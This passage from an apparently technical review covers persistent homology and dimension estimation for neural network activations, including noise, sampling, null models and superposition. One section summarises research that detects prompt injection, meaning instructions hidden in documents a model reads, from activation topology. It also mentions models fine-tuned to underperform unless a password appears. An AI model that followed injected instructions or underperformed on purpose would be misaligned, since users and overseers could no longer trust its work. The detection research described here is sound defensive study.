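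The barcode doesn't depend on how the points are labeled. If a model placed the weekdays around the circle in a scrambled order, the barcode would be the same. A long loop bar therefore shows that the points surround a hole, but a researcher has to check separately that the days appear in order around the loop.

### The stability theorem

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, describe persistent homology as "provably robust to noise". The proof is a stability theorem. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer published the first version in 2007, and Chazal, de Silva and Oudot extended it to Vietoris–Rips complexes in 2014. Suppose that clouds $X$ and $Y$ have the same number of points, and that for some way of pairing them,

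$$\bigl|\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert - \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\,\bigr| \le \delta \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

Then we can match the bars of $X$ with those of $Y$ so that the births and deaths of matched bars differ by at most $\delta$. Any unmatched bar is at most $2\delta$ long.

In the weekday example, the loop bar has length 1.082, so the loop survives any change with $\delta$ below 0.541. If every point moves by at most $s$, the distance between any two points changes by at most $2s$, so each weekday can move by up to 0.27, about a quarter of the radius, without destroying the loop.

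The theorem's condition covers every pair of points. If one activation moves far, $\delta$ is large even if all the others stay still, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing. As with dimension estimates, small shifts also add up over many coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 0.005 in every coordinate moves a point by 0.32, which is more than the 0.27 that the weekday circle can safely tolerate. So persistent homology is robust to changes that are small compared with the lengths of the bars, but researchers have to check case by case whether the noise in activations is that small.

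### Why the clouds are small

The number of simplices grows very fast with the number of points. To find loops in 1,000 points, the algorithm may have to consider up to 166 million triangles. To find voids, it may also have to consider up to 41 billion tetrahedra. Doubling the number of points multiplies the triangles by about eight and the tetrahedra by about sixteen. Across all dimensions, $n$ points have about $2^n$ simplices. Ripser, the program used in most of the studies below, avoids storing most of the matrix, but the number of simplices still grows just as fast. Fay and colleagues could not compute the barcode of their full data set of more than 62,000 examples, so they used random subsamples of 4,096.

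This is why most studies of activations use between a hundred and a few thousand points and stop at loops. Voids are also harder to interpret, because they can appear when the underlying shape has none. For example, six points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 produce a void between thresholds 1.732 and 2, when every point has an edge to all the others except the opposite one and the triangles form a hollow octahedron.

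Finding components takes far less computation than finding loops or holes, since it requires only the edges. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, note that the lifetimes of the components equal the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. Two components merge each time the threshold reaches the length of one of these edges. Other methods also use these lengths.

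### A dimension from component lifetimes

Because component lifetimes are distances between nearby points, they contain information about dimension. In a $d$-dimensional set, $n$ random points have gaps of roughly $n^{-1/d}$, and the spanning tree has $n-1$ edges. If $\ell_i$ are the edge lengths and $\alpha$ is a power between 0 and $d$, this gives

$$E_\alpha(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ell_i^{\,\alpha} \;\approx\; C\, n \cdot n^{-\alpha/d} = C\,n^{(d-\alpha)/d}.$$

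To estimate $d$, a researcher draws subsamples of several sizes, computes $E_\alpha$ for each, and fits a straight line to $\log E_\alpha$ against $\log n$. If the slope is $m$, then

$$\hat d = \frac{\alpha}{1-m}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the sum is the total length of the tree. For random points in a square, quadrupling the number of points roughly doubles the tree's length, so the slope is 0.5 and the dimension is 2.

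Like TwoNN, this estimate is sensitive to small errors when the dimension is high. A slope of 0.95 gives a dimension of 20, and a slope of 0.96 gives 25. Near-duplicate points affect it less than they affect TwoNN, because a tiny edge adds almost nothing to the sum, whereas a tiny nearest-neighbor distance in TwoNN produces a huge ratio.

Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) used this persistent-homology dimension to detect machine-written text. Unusually, their cloud consists of the token vectors of a single text. The average dimension was about 9 for human writing in several alphabetic languages, and about 1.5 lower for text written by the language models of the time. These dimensions correspond to slopes of 0.889 and 0.867, which are so close that it takes a reasonably long text to tell them apart. The estimate describes how the tokens of one passage spread out, but it doesn't use loops or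 identify the cloud's shape.

### When theory predicts the shape

The best-known success of persistent homology with neural data comes from rats. A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing but shifted relative to one another. When the rat walks one lattice spacing along either of two lattice directions, the module's joint activity returns to its starting state. Models of the circuit therefore predicted that these activity states form a torus, a surface that closes up in two directions, before anyone could record enough cells to check.

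Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded grid cells in rats and found the predicted barcode: one long component bar, two long loop bars and one long void bar. They compared the bar lengths with those from data shuffled to break the timing relations between cells. They also found that the animal's position in the room corresponded to position on the torus, and that the torus remained during sleep. The prediction mattered a lot because most point clouds have a few bars that look longer than the rest and are easy to explain afterwards, but very few would match a list of Betti numbers specified in advance.

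*CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit, computes the barcode, tests it against shuffled data, and then uses each long-lived loop to assign an angle to every data point. A researcher can plot these angles on a map of the animal's path to see whether they vary with its position. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) applies the test for a torus to artificial recurrent networks. It reduces their activity to seven principal components before computing the barcode, and also uses shuffled data as the control.

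Networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face offer a similar opportunity. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained networks to compute $(a+b) \bmod 59$. Earlier work had found that each first-layer neuron responds roughly as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R), \qquad \theta_a = 2\pi f a/59,$$

with a frequency $f$ that it shares with a group of other neurons. The team proved that the shape of a group's activity depends on the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the 3,481 input pairs fill a flat disc. If they vary independently, the pairs lie on a torus in four dimensions.

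They then computed Betti numbers for 100 training runs of each of four architectures, at depths of one to three layers. In the first layer, three of the architectures mostly gave discs. The fourth, which receives the two numbers side by side rather than added or mixed by attention, gave a torus. Later layers moved towards a circle, the natural shape for the answer because the sums wrap around after 58. Researchers had previously thought that two of the three disc-forming architectures used different algorithms, and the result bears on that dispute.

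This study identifies the shape of a single representation. The team first sorted the neurons by frequency, so each cloud contains the activity of one group rather than the whole layer. The disc results are the weak point because a disc has no loops, so the algorithm reports a disc whenever it misses a loop. It reported discs among the networks' outputs, and every one the team checked by hand was really a ring whose hole was too small to detect.

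*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that persistent loops also emerge in the representations of networks that grok, or suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training examples. Its control experiments associate the loops with generalising rather than memorising.

### Classes that merge into single pieces

Experiments by Naitzat and colleagues made persistent homology popular for studying layers. They trained classifiers to tell two classes apart with an error of about 0.01 per cent on new data, and tracked the Betti numbers of each class from layer to layer in more than 10,000 experiments. Much of the data was simulated, so they knew its true shape at the start. In one example, the first class is five discs in a square and the second is the rest of the square. As the discs pass through a network with three neurons per layer, their number of components drops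 from 5 to 4, stays at 4 for two more layers, and then drops to 2 and finally 1.

Almost every network reduced each of the two classes to a single piece without holes. ReLU networks did this faster than networks with the smooth function tanh, probably because ReLU can collapse part of a shape to a point, whereas tanh is one-to-one and can do so only through rounding errors. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, later proved bounds on how much a ReLU network of a given architecture can simplify Betti numbers. Deep networks can simplify them exponentially more than shallow ones.

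The Betti numbers in these experiments describe shapes, and the starting shapes were known. But the simple end state is close to the training objective, since a classifier that gives every member of a class the same output maps them all to the same point. We shouldn't expect the same simplification in a language model's middle layers, which have to keep many distinctions for later use.

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) study the same question in larger networks but use only components. Their software takes the activations of a small labelled set, such as 200 images, 20 from each of ten classes, and plots how the points merge as the threshold rises. In an image transformer, the classes merged quickly at layer 9 and stayed separate longer at layer 11. They acknowledge that the components are essentially those of single-linkage clustering, a much older method that repeatedly joins the two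 closest groups.

HOLE produces pictures for a person to inspect; it doesn't identify a shape or feed a classifier. By default, the software chooses which thresholds to display by how well the resulting groups match the true labels, so a good match in the picture partly reflects that choice. Leaving out loops was deliberate. Athreya and Rosen argue that a loop would describe the shape of one class's cloud, which has no bearing on whether that class is separate from the others.

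### Barcode statistics as classifier inputs

Researchers studying language models usually reduce each barcode to a list of numbers, such as the average scale at which components die, the number of loops and the total length of the bars. They then look for differences in these numbers between conditions, rather than trying to identify a shape.

Fay and colleagues applied persistent homology to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model is asked to read. They took last-token activations from clean and poisoned inputs for six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer they studied, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations from each group, computed the barcodes, and summarised each with 41 statistics. After they removed statistics that were strongly correlated with others, a logistic regression separated clean from poisoned subsamples perfectly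 at every layer.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because each barcode describes 4,096 inputs of the same kind and the classifier never has to classify a single prompt. The subsamples also overlap. The 64 draws of 4,096 total 262,144 activations per group, but the data set is a fraction of that size, so the test barcodes contain many of the activations used in the training barcodes. On single activations from Mistral-7B, a simple linear classifier was at least 99.5 per cent accurate at all five layers tested. Fay and colleagues accept that linear methods can tell the groups apart, and they present the barcodes as a way to find out how the groups differ.

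The largest difference is in the average death of the components, which is the average edge length of the spanning tree. It is higher for poisoned activations, so they lie farther apart. They also form fewer loops, which appear later and last slightly longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". Part of it arises because the poisoned cloud is larger. In the last layer of Mistral-7B, loops in the poisoned cloud appear 14.7 units later on average but last only 0.3 units longer. A uniform expansion would not change the number of loops, but the poisoned clouds have about 166 fewer, so size can't be the whole explanation.

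The pattern is also less general than the paper suggests. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the number of loops rises at some layers and falls at others. A second experiment used models that Fay and colleagues had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. In Mistral-7B, the underperforming state had later births than the normal one in the first two of the five layers studied, and earlier births in the other three.

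None of this identifies a shape, and the paper states that it doesn't interpret the loops. The difference seems to be coarse, because 30 subsamples of only 100 points each were enough for perfect classification in the middle and last layers of Mistral-7B, and 100 points in a 4,096-dimensional space can't reveal much fine structure.

Fay and colleagues also computed barcodes for single inputs, using a different kind of point cloud. Each point represents one coordinate of the activation, plotted by its value at one layer and its value at the next. Most points lie near the diagonal because the values change little, and loops form among the points farther away. In Mistral-7B, clean and poisoned inputs diverged from about layer 12 onwards. These loops are patterns in a scatter plot of coordinates and do not indicate loops in activation space.

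One way to account for the size of the point cloud is to repeat the analysis after rescaling. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) tracks the total lifetime of loops, a barcode statistic, in a network's second-to-last layer while the network trains on partly wrong labels. It recomputes the statistic with unit-length activations, cosine distances, standardised coordinates, and the whole cloud scaled to a common size. Comparing the results shows how much of a change comes from the cloud growing.

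### Tracking a language model during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) followed four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters as they were fine-tuned to be helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the last-token activations for 250 prompts of one type at five layers. They drew 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud and used much the same list of 41 statistics. To measure how fast the topology was changing, they computed a distance between the loop diagrams of successive checkpoints.

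This speed rose, peaked and fell early in training, with the peak around step 20 of 300 in Gemma-3-1B. To check that the timing was real, the team shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recomputed the speed. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective, the real order had significantly more change in the first third of training than the shuffled orders. Simpler measures, such as how far the centre of the cloud moved, showed the same early burst but then dropped to almost nothing, while the loop measure stayed higher for longer.

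It is doubtful that the loops mean anything. As a control, Malhotra and colleagues drew random points from a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, using the same number of points and coordinates as the activations. This cloud is a featureless ball, yet it produced about 238 loops. Its component lifetimes had an entropy of about 5.07, close to the values in the fine-tuned models. With 160 points there are 159 finite component bars, so the entropy can't exceed $\log 159 \approx 5.07$, which it reaches when all the bars have the same length. By this statistic, the models' activations look much like random points that are all about equally far from their neighbours. The team concludes that single statistics are uninformative and that the signal is in how many of them change together.

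The longer-lasting change in the loop diagrams could also come from short, accidental loops. A point cloud with hundreds of them will have a slightly different set after every small update. Computing the same measure on random clouds that drift by the same amount would test this.

Malhotra and colleagues point out that treating 64 overlapping subsamples of one cloud as independent observations makes the results look far more significant than they are. They base their claim that the three objectives leave different traces on effect sizes, because they had only one complete run per objective, too few for the permutation test to give a result. For the early phase, they had three runs per objective in three of the models, and the objectives were indistinguishable, with p-values above 0.9.

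### One question as a point cloud

Jiang and colleagues use barcodes to detect questions that are ambiguous or lack the information needed to answer them. Like Tulchinskii and colleagues, they make a cloud from one text, using the activations of all the question's tokens at one layer. They then train a logistic regression on seven statistics of the cloud's barcode. On AmbigQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions, this classifier averaged an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 78.6 per cent over eight models. A classifier using the seven most informative neurons averaged 75.5 per cent. The barcode statistics did better in five models and worse in three. On a harder task with nine categories, the barcode statistics averaged 39.4 per cent and the neurons 36.6 per cent.

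The AmbigQA scores for all eight models fall between 78.0 and 79.3 per cent, while the scores from single neurons range from 67 to 84. The similarity across models could mean that the barcode reflects something they all share, or that it reflects something about the text. Several of the seven statistics depend on the number of tokens. One, for example, is the share of total component lifetime that belongs to the five longest bars, which in a cloud of evenly spaced points is 5 divided by the number of bars. A classifier given only the length of the question would be a useful baseline.

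Jiang and colleagues also use the stability theorem to prove that two of the statistics separate clear from ambiguous questions. The proof assumes that ambiguous questions have either well-separated groups of tokens or a large loop, that clear questions have neither, and that the model distorts these ideal arrangements only slightly. Real questions may not meet these assumptions, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that they do, because a logistic regression on barcode statistics can succeed for other reasons. The method does not establish that any question forms a particular shape.

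## When does persistent homology give the wrong shape?

The stability theorem gives no useful guarantee if the noise is large compared with the loop. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates moves a point by about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, which can be larger than the whole shape.

### A noisy circle in 50 dimensions

Take 1,000 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Without noise, the loop appears almost immediately and dies at $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, when a triangle first surrounds the centre. Now place the circle in 50 dimensions and add noise of 0.25 to every coordinate. Each point moves by about 1.77, which is more than the radius. The noise is almost perpendicular to the line between any two points, so by Pythagoras the squares add up:

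$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i' - x_j'\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 D.$$

Squared distances grow by $2 \times 0.0625 \times 50 = 6.25$ on average. If every squared distance grew by exactly this much, the loop would appear at $\sqrt{6.25} = 2.5$ and die at $\sqrt{3 + 6.25} \approx 3.04$. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of coordinates.

| Coordinates, each with noise 0.25 | Loop appears | Loop dies | Length of bar | Death divided by birth |
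|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.04 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 7.91 | 8.09 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 4,096 | 22.63 | 22.69 | 0.07 | 1.003 |

The gain in squared distance differs randomly from pair to pair, and this variation creates accidental loops. It makes the distances vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25, however many coordinates there are. In 4,096 dimensions, that standard deviation is almost four times the length of the true loop's bar. If every pair gained the same amount, the edges would enter in the same order as before, and a researcher could recover the original barcode by subtracting 6.25 from every squared distance.

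Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, measured the damage on five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a circle pinched almost into a figure eight, a sphere and a torus. They sampled 1,000 points from each, placed them in up to 50 dimensions and added noise of up to 0.35 per coordinate. To score a barcode that should contain one loop, they took the lengths $p_1$ and $p_2$ of its two longest loop bars and computed

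$$s = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}.$$

The score is close to 1 if one bar is much longer than the rest. For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score fell quickly as the noise increased and reached zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the method found no loop beyond about 30 dimensions.

The scoring exaggerates the failure because Damrich and colleagues set the score to zero unless at least one loop's death was at least 1.25 times its birth. The idealised loop in 50 dimensions has a ratio of 1.22, so it would fail this rule even if it stood out clearly. But they also report that the true loop disappears among the accidental ones in the persistence diagram, so the rule isn't the main cause of the failure.

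In two dimensions, noise destroys the loop by pushing some points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills in early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but noise still destroys the loop by making all the distances similar.

### Random walks on a graph of neighbours

The distances become similar but not equal. In the 50-dimensional example, the average squared distance is about 6.25 between points that started side by side and 10.25 between points that started on opposite sides, so most of a point's nearest neighbours still come from its own part of the circle.

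Damrich and colleagues recommend building a graph that joins each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, then computing new distances from the graph and using those for persistent homology. The length of the shortest path through the graph is an obvious choice, but it works poorly, because one wrong edge across the circle creates a shortcut. Spectral distances instead depend on every route between two points. Imagine a walker who follows a random edge at each step, and let $H_{ij}$ be the average number of steps from point $i$ until the walker first reaches point $j$. If point $i$ has $g_i$ edges and $V$ is the sum of all the $g_i$, the corrected effective resistance is

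$$R_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij} + H_{ji}}{V} - \frac{1}{g_i} - \frac{1}{g_j} + \frac{2a_{ij}}{g_i g_j},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins the two points and 0 otherwise. The first term is the electrical resistance between $i$ and $j$ if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. In a large graph this term approaches $1/g_i + 1/g_j$, which depends only on how many edges the two points have, and the other terms correct for that. The diffusion distance is another spectral distance. It compares where two walkers are likely to be after a fixed number of steps if one starts at $i$ and the other at $j$.

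A few wrong edges hardly affect either distance, because a random walker seldom takes them. On the circle in 50 dimensions, both distances gave nearly perfect scores up to a noise level of about 0.3. In other tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, persistent homology found the loop in more than ten times as many dimensions with spectral distances as with ordinary ones, but eventually failed with both.

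Effective resistance and diffusion distance also need a dense sample. On the torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than ordinary distance, and diffusion distance did worse. Both did best on denser samples of the torus, but larger samples take a lot of computation. Finding the loops in 1,000 points from a sphere took about a second, while finding the voids as well took over an hour.

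The scores are somewhat optimistic, because Damrich and colleagues knew the true shapes and report the best setting of each method for each data set. But the advantage held over a wide range of settings, and also on six real data sets of gene activity in single cells, where biologists already knew which cycles to expect. The paper suggests neural network activations as a future application. No one has yet proved that spectral distances overcome high-dimensional noise.

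### Many dimensions and few points

*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a fixed number of points as the number $D$ of noisy coordinates grows without limit. The true shape occupies a fixed number of coordinates, and every coordinate has independent noise of the same size $\sigma$. All the distances between points then approach $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, so the cloud approaches a regular simplex, a set of equally distant points like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. All the edges of a regular simplex enter at the same threshold, so the points all connect at the same time and no loops appear.

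The noisy cloud still has some loops, because its distances aren't exactly equal. Hiraoka and colleagues proved that these loops appear at ever larger thresholds while their lifetimes stay bounded, so the ratio of death to birth approaches 1.

Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised principal component analysis as a remedy. It projects the points onto the first $s$ principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. They prove that the distance between the resulting barcode and the true one stays bounded as the number of coordinates grows. This guarantee is weak because the rescaled cloud has a fixed size, so its bars can't be far from those of any other small cloud. Their proof relies on noise dominating the components, so the barcode approaches the one that pure noise would give after the same projection and rescaling. In this limit, the remedy returns the bars to a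 sensible range but doesn't recover the loop.

Principal component analysis works much better with more points. The circle has a variance of 0.5 in each of its two directions. A standard result from random-matrix theory implies that the analysis starts to detect these directions when the number of points exceeds $D(\sigma^2/0.5)^2$. For $D = 4{,}096$ coordinates and noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, that is 64 points, and an accurate estimate takes many more. Seven weekday activations would be far too few, but several hundred from varied prompts could be enough.

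A researcher also has to choose how many components to keep. When Damrich and colleagues tried this remedy, keeping too many components left noise in the data, and keeping too few removed part of the shape. Rescaling the components gave no consistent benefit. The noise in activations is unlikely to be equal in all directions. If other concepts or a few dominant coordinates vary more than the concept under study, the first components will describe them instead.

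### Stray points and gaps in the sample

A single stray point can shorten a loop's bar. Suppose one extra point lies at the centre of a noiseless, densely sampled circle of radius 1. Its distance to every other point is 1, so at a threshold of 1 it forms a triangle with each pair of neighbouring points on the circle. These triangles fill the hole, so the loop dies at 1 instead of 1.73. For a circle of weekdays, a prompt that mentions no particular day might produce such a point if its activation lies near the average of the seven days.

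Density-aware filtrations reduce this problem by making isolated points enter later. One method computes each point's distance to measure (DTM), the root-mean-square distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. In one version, an edge enters at a threshold equal to the distance between its endpoints plus their two DTM values. The DTM is close to 0 for points on the dense circle and 1 for the point at the centre. The edges to the centre now enter at 2, after the loop has died at 1.73.

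Damrich and colleagues tested this by adding up to 200 random outliers to the noisy circle. In two dimensions, just 50 outliers lowered the score for ordinary distances but not for DTM distances. In 50 dimensions, outliers hardly affected either one, because the space is so large that they seldom land in the middle of the circle. Effective resistance did slightly worse with outliers, and diffusion distance got steadily worse as their number grew. With noise in every coordinate, however, the DTM method lost the loop at a lower noise level than ordinary distances did. Such noise gives every point a large DTM, and adding this to the distances brings the ratio of death to birth closer to 1.

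Uneven sampling can create a false loop. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface without a hole. If the greys lie near the bottom of the bowl, prompts with only vivid colours would leave that part empty, and the remaining points would form a ring. Persistent homology would then detect a loop that exists in the sample but not in the model's representation of colour.

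Missing values can also hide a loop. Suppose a model represents the 24 hours of the day on a circle, but the prompts mention only times between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. These times cover only 150 degrees of the circle, so no loop appears, and no filtration can make up for the missing inputs. In general, a loop on a circle is undetectable if the sample has a gap wider than 120 degrees, because any edge across the gap enters only at a scale where triangles also fill the hole.

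### How long does a bar have to be?

Every barcode with loops has a longest loop bar, even if the data are pure noise. A common rule is to treat the bars above the widest gap in bar length as real. Damrich and colleagues tried this rule on circles with noise of 0.3 in 50 dimensions, using the Fermat distance, which is density-based. In nine of ten trials, the widest gap came right after the longest bar, so the rule correctly reported one loop. But when they traced that loop through the points, it clearly followed noise instead of the circle in eight of the nine trials.

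Subsampling shows whether a loop recurs when the sample changes. Reani and Bobrowski's cycle matching method matches loops in the original sample to loops in resampled versions and scores each by how well it recurs. On the noisy circle with ordinary distances, cycle matching didn't help once the noise exceeded 0.1. At 0.25, the true loop had an average score of 0.1, while some accidental loops scored above 0.9 in one or two of the three resamples. With diffusion distances, the true loop had the highest score at every noise level tested. Resampling therefore can't make up for distances that no longer reflect the shape. Drawing points with replacement also repeats some of them, which reduces the effective sample size.

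A confidence set uses the stability theorem to set a minimum bar length. The researcher measures how far the points in the full sample are from the nearest points in random subsamples, and uses these distances to estimate how much the barcode could differ from that of the underlying set. Any bar shorter than this estimate counts as noise. The method assumes that the points lie on the underlying set or very close to it. In the 50-dimensional example, even nearest neighbours are almost 2 apart, so the minimum length would exceed the length of every loop bar, and the method would reject the true loop along with the accidental ones.

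Another approach is to compare the data with a null model, which generates random clouds that share some simple statistics with the data but lack the structure in question. If the longest loop in the data is longer than the longest loop in each of 99 random clouds, the p-value is 0.01. The result depends heavily on which statistics the null model preserves.

- Shuffling the values of each coordinate separately across the points preserves the distribution of every coordinate but removes the correlations between them. A flat disc that lies at an angle to thousands of coordinate axes turns into a high-dimensional ball, in which all distances are similar and loops die soon after they appear. The disc's own accidental loops have larger ratios of death to birth, so this test could report a loop where there is none.
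- Drawing points from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the data also preserves how the variance is spread over linear directions. The comparison for a disc is then a flat, round cloud in the same plane, which is much fairer. The normal distribution that Malhotra and colleagues used had equal spread in all directions, so it didn't provide this control.

A loop that is significant under the second null model may still not be a continuous ring. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 produce a loop bar from about 1 to 1.41, so a concept with only four separate values could pass the test.

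Scanning many layers and concepts produces false positives even with a good null model. Testing 100 concepts at 32 layers means 3,200 tests, so a threshold of 0.01 would give about 32 significant loops by chance. Correcting for this by dividing a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests gives about 0.000016, and a p-value that small requires roughly 64,000 random clouds per test. It takes less computation to choose a layer and a concept using half the prompts, then run one test on the other half. Finding the same loop at several neighbouring layers does not provide independent confirmation, because each layer starts from the output of the one before.

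### Shapes without holes

Some different shapes have the same homology, so Betti numbers can't distinguish them even with unlimited, noise-free data. An arc, a disc, a curved sheet and a solid ball can each shrink continuously to a single point, so each has the same Betti numbers as a point, with one component and no loops or voids. The component lifetimes can still help estimate their dimension.

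The values of a concept such as age or temperature have two ends, so we would expect a barcode without loops whether the model represents them along a straight line or a strongly curved one. Persistent homology therefore can't test whether such a feature is one-dimensional and linear. It also doesn't capture how separate pieces are arranged, so two linked circles have the same Betti numbers as two circles far apart.

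The barcode of a shape without holes can contain a long loop bar. Some models place the integers on a helix, which is an open curve. But if neighbouring turns are close together, edges join them at a fairly small threshold and the helix becomes a tube, which has a loop. The bar lasts until triangles fill the inside of the tube. The bar is still useful evidence that the representation is periodic.

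### Loops in plots of principal components

Researchers often first notice a possible loop in a plot of two principal components. Such plots can contain arches and loops whenever the data vary smoothly along an order, such as age or time. If the similarity between two points depends only on how far apart they are in that order, the principal components are approximately waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the link between principal components and Fourier analysis for physical systems that look the same at every position.

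*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) gives a clear demonstration. In a random walk, every step goes in a random direction, so the path has no structure beyond its order. The paper shows that after $t$ of $n$ steps, the walk's position along the $k$-th principal component is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

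where $\lambda_k$ is the component's eigenvalue. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this formula closely.

Plotting the first two components gives an arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ is a parabola in $\cos\theta$. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself once, forming a loop that contains two-thirds of the steps. The walk doesn't return to its earlier positions in the full space. The squared distance between two steps there is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, so ranking pairs of points by distance gives nearly the same order as it would for evenly spaced points on a line. Persistent homology on the full distances would find no long-lived loop, but it would find one in the plot of the second and third components. Projecting onto a few components can reduce noise, but it can also create a false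 loop. In this case, keeping the first component as well would separate the two parts of the curve that seem to cross.

Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Shinn that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, produce oscillating principal components even if the signals don't oscillate. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts. Suppose all neurons respond with the same bump $z(t)$, but researchers record them in different sessions, so neuron $i$ has a small time shift $\tau_i$ and a strength $a_i$. Its response is then

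$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, the population's activity would move out and back along a line. With them, the term in $z'$ is positive on the way out and negative on the way back, so the path becomes a closed loop. A language model computes all the coordinates of an activation together, so it has no such recording shifts, but smooth variation can still produce arches.

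*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) checks for this artefact in a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. In the artefact, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The network's representations of proton number instead showed a clear split between even and odd numbers, which smoothness alone would not produce. This is good evidence against the artefact, although it comes from inspecting plots rather than a formal test.

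Another check for a cyclical concept is to compare the first two principal components. On a round, evenly sampled ring, they have equal variance, and each completes one full wave around the ring. In a long random walk, the first component has about four times the variance of the second and completes only half a wave. If the months form a ring, December should also be about as close to January in the full activation space as January is to February.

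## What does superposition do to measurements on raw activations?

An activation in a language model usually carries many concepts at once. The activation at the last token of a Wikipedia passage may reflect the topic, the language, the year under discussion and the grammar of the sentence in the same 4,096 numbers. Even a perfect estimator with unlimited, noise-free data would measure the dimension or topology of the combination rather than of any one concept.

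### How shapes combine when they add

Bhalla and colleagues describe the combination with a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad |S| \ll M$$

Here $M$ is the number of concept manifolds, $S$ is the small set active on this input, $m_i$ is a point on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the spanning dimensions of all $M$ manifolds add up to more than the ambient dimension. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because they can prove results about it, and they don't claim that real networks follow it.

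Suppose two circles are active, in planes that share only the zero vector, and each activation is the sum of one point from each circle. A linear map can then recover both points from the sum, so each pair of angles gives a different activation. The set of activations is therefore topologically a torus, with dimension 2, two independent loops and one void.

Dimensions add whenever the active subspaces are independent, meaning that no non-zero vector in one is a sum of vectors from the others. The subspaces don't have to be perpendicular. A layer with 4,096 coordinates doesn't have room for 10,000 circles in independent planes, which would take 20,000 dimensions, but any 50 of the circles need only 100.

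Ten active circles make a ten-dimensional torus. Covering it with ten positions per circle would take $10^{10}$ activations. With 10,000 random activations, persistent homology is unlikely to find the circles. If each circle has radius 1, the ten loops of a densely sampled torus die at a distance threshold of 1.73, the same as for a single circle. But about nine in ten of the 10,000 points have no neighbour within that distance.

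TwoNN is more accurate. A rough calculation puts its estimate at about 11, close to the true dimension of 10. But the estimate doesn't show that the concepts are circles, because ten open arcs or ten ordinary directions whose strengths vary independently would also have dimension 10.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) multiply each active part by a number that measures how strongly the input has that feature. If this number varies, a circle contributes two dimensions to the cloud, one for the angle and one for the strength. If it can fall to zero, the ring fills in and the loop disappears.

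Sums can have fewer loops when the active subspaces overlap. For example, if two circles in the same plane are centred on the origin and have radii 1 and 0.4, their sums fill a ring between radii 0.6 and 1.4, which has one loop instead of two. If both radii are 1, the sums fill a disc of radius 2, which has no loop.

### Different inputs activate different sets

A cloud of raw activations also mixes inputs with different sets of active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) counts the possible sets as $\sum_{i \le k} \binom{n}{i}$ for $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active. With 10,000 features and $k = 10$, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets. Each set has its own sum of manifolds, so the cloud is a union of pieces. A piece with five active circles has dimension 5 and a piece with fifteen has dimension 15, so the whole cloud has no single dimension.

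Real text repeats combinations of concepts far more often than random choice would, but in a sample of 10,000 passages, many activations probably still have a set of active features that no other activation shares exactly. The nearest neighbours of such an activation have different active sets, and their distances from it depend largely on how many features the inputs share. An estimate from raw activations may therefore reflect how many features are active and how much the sets overlap more than the shape of any feature.

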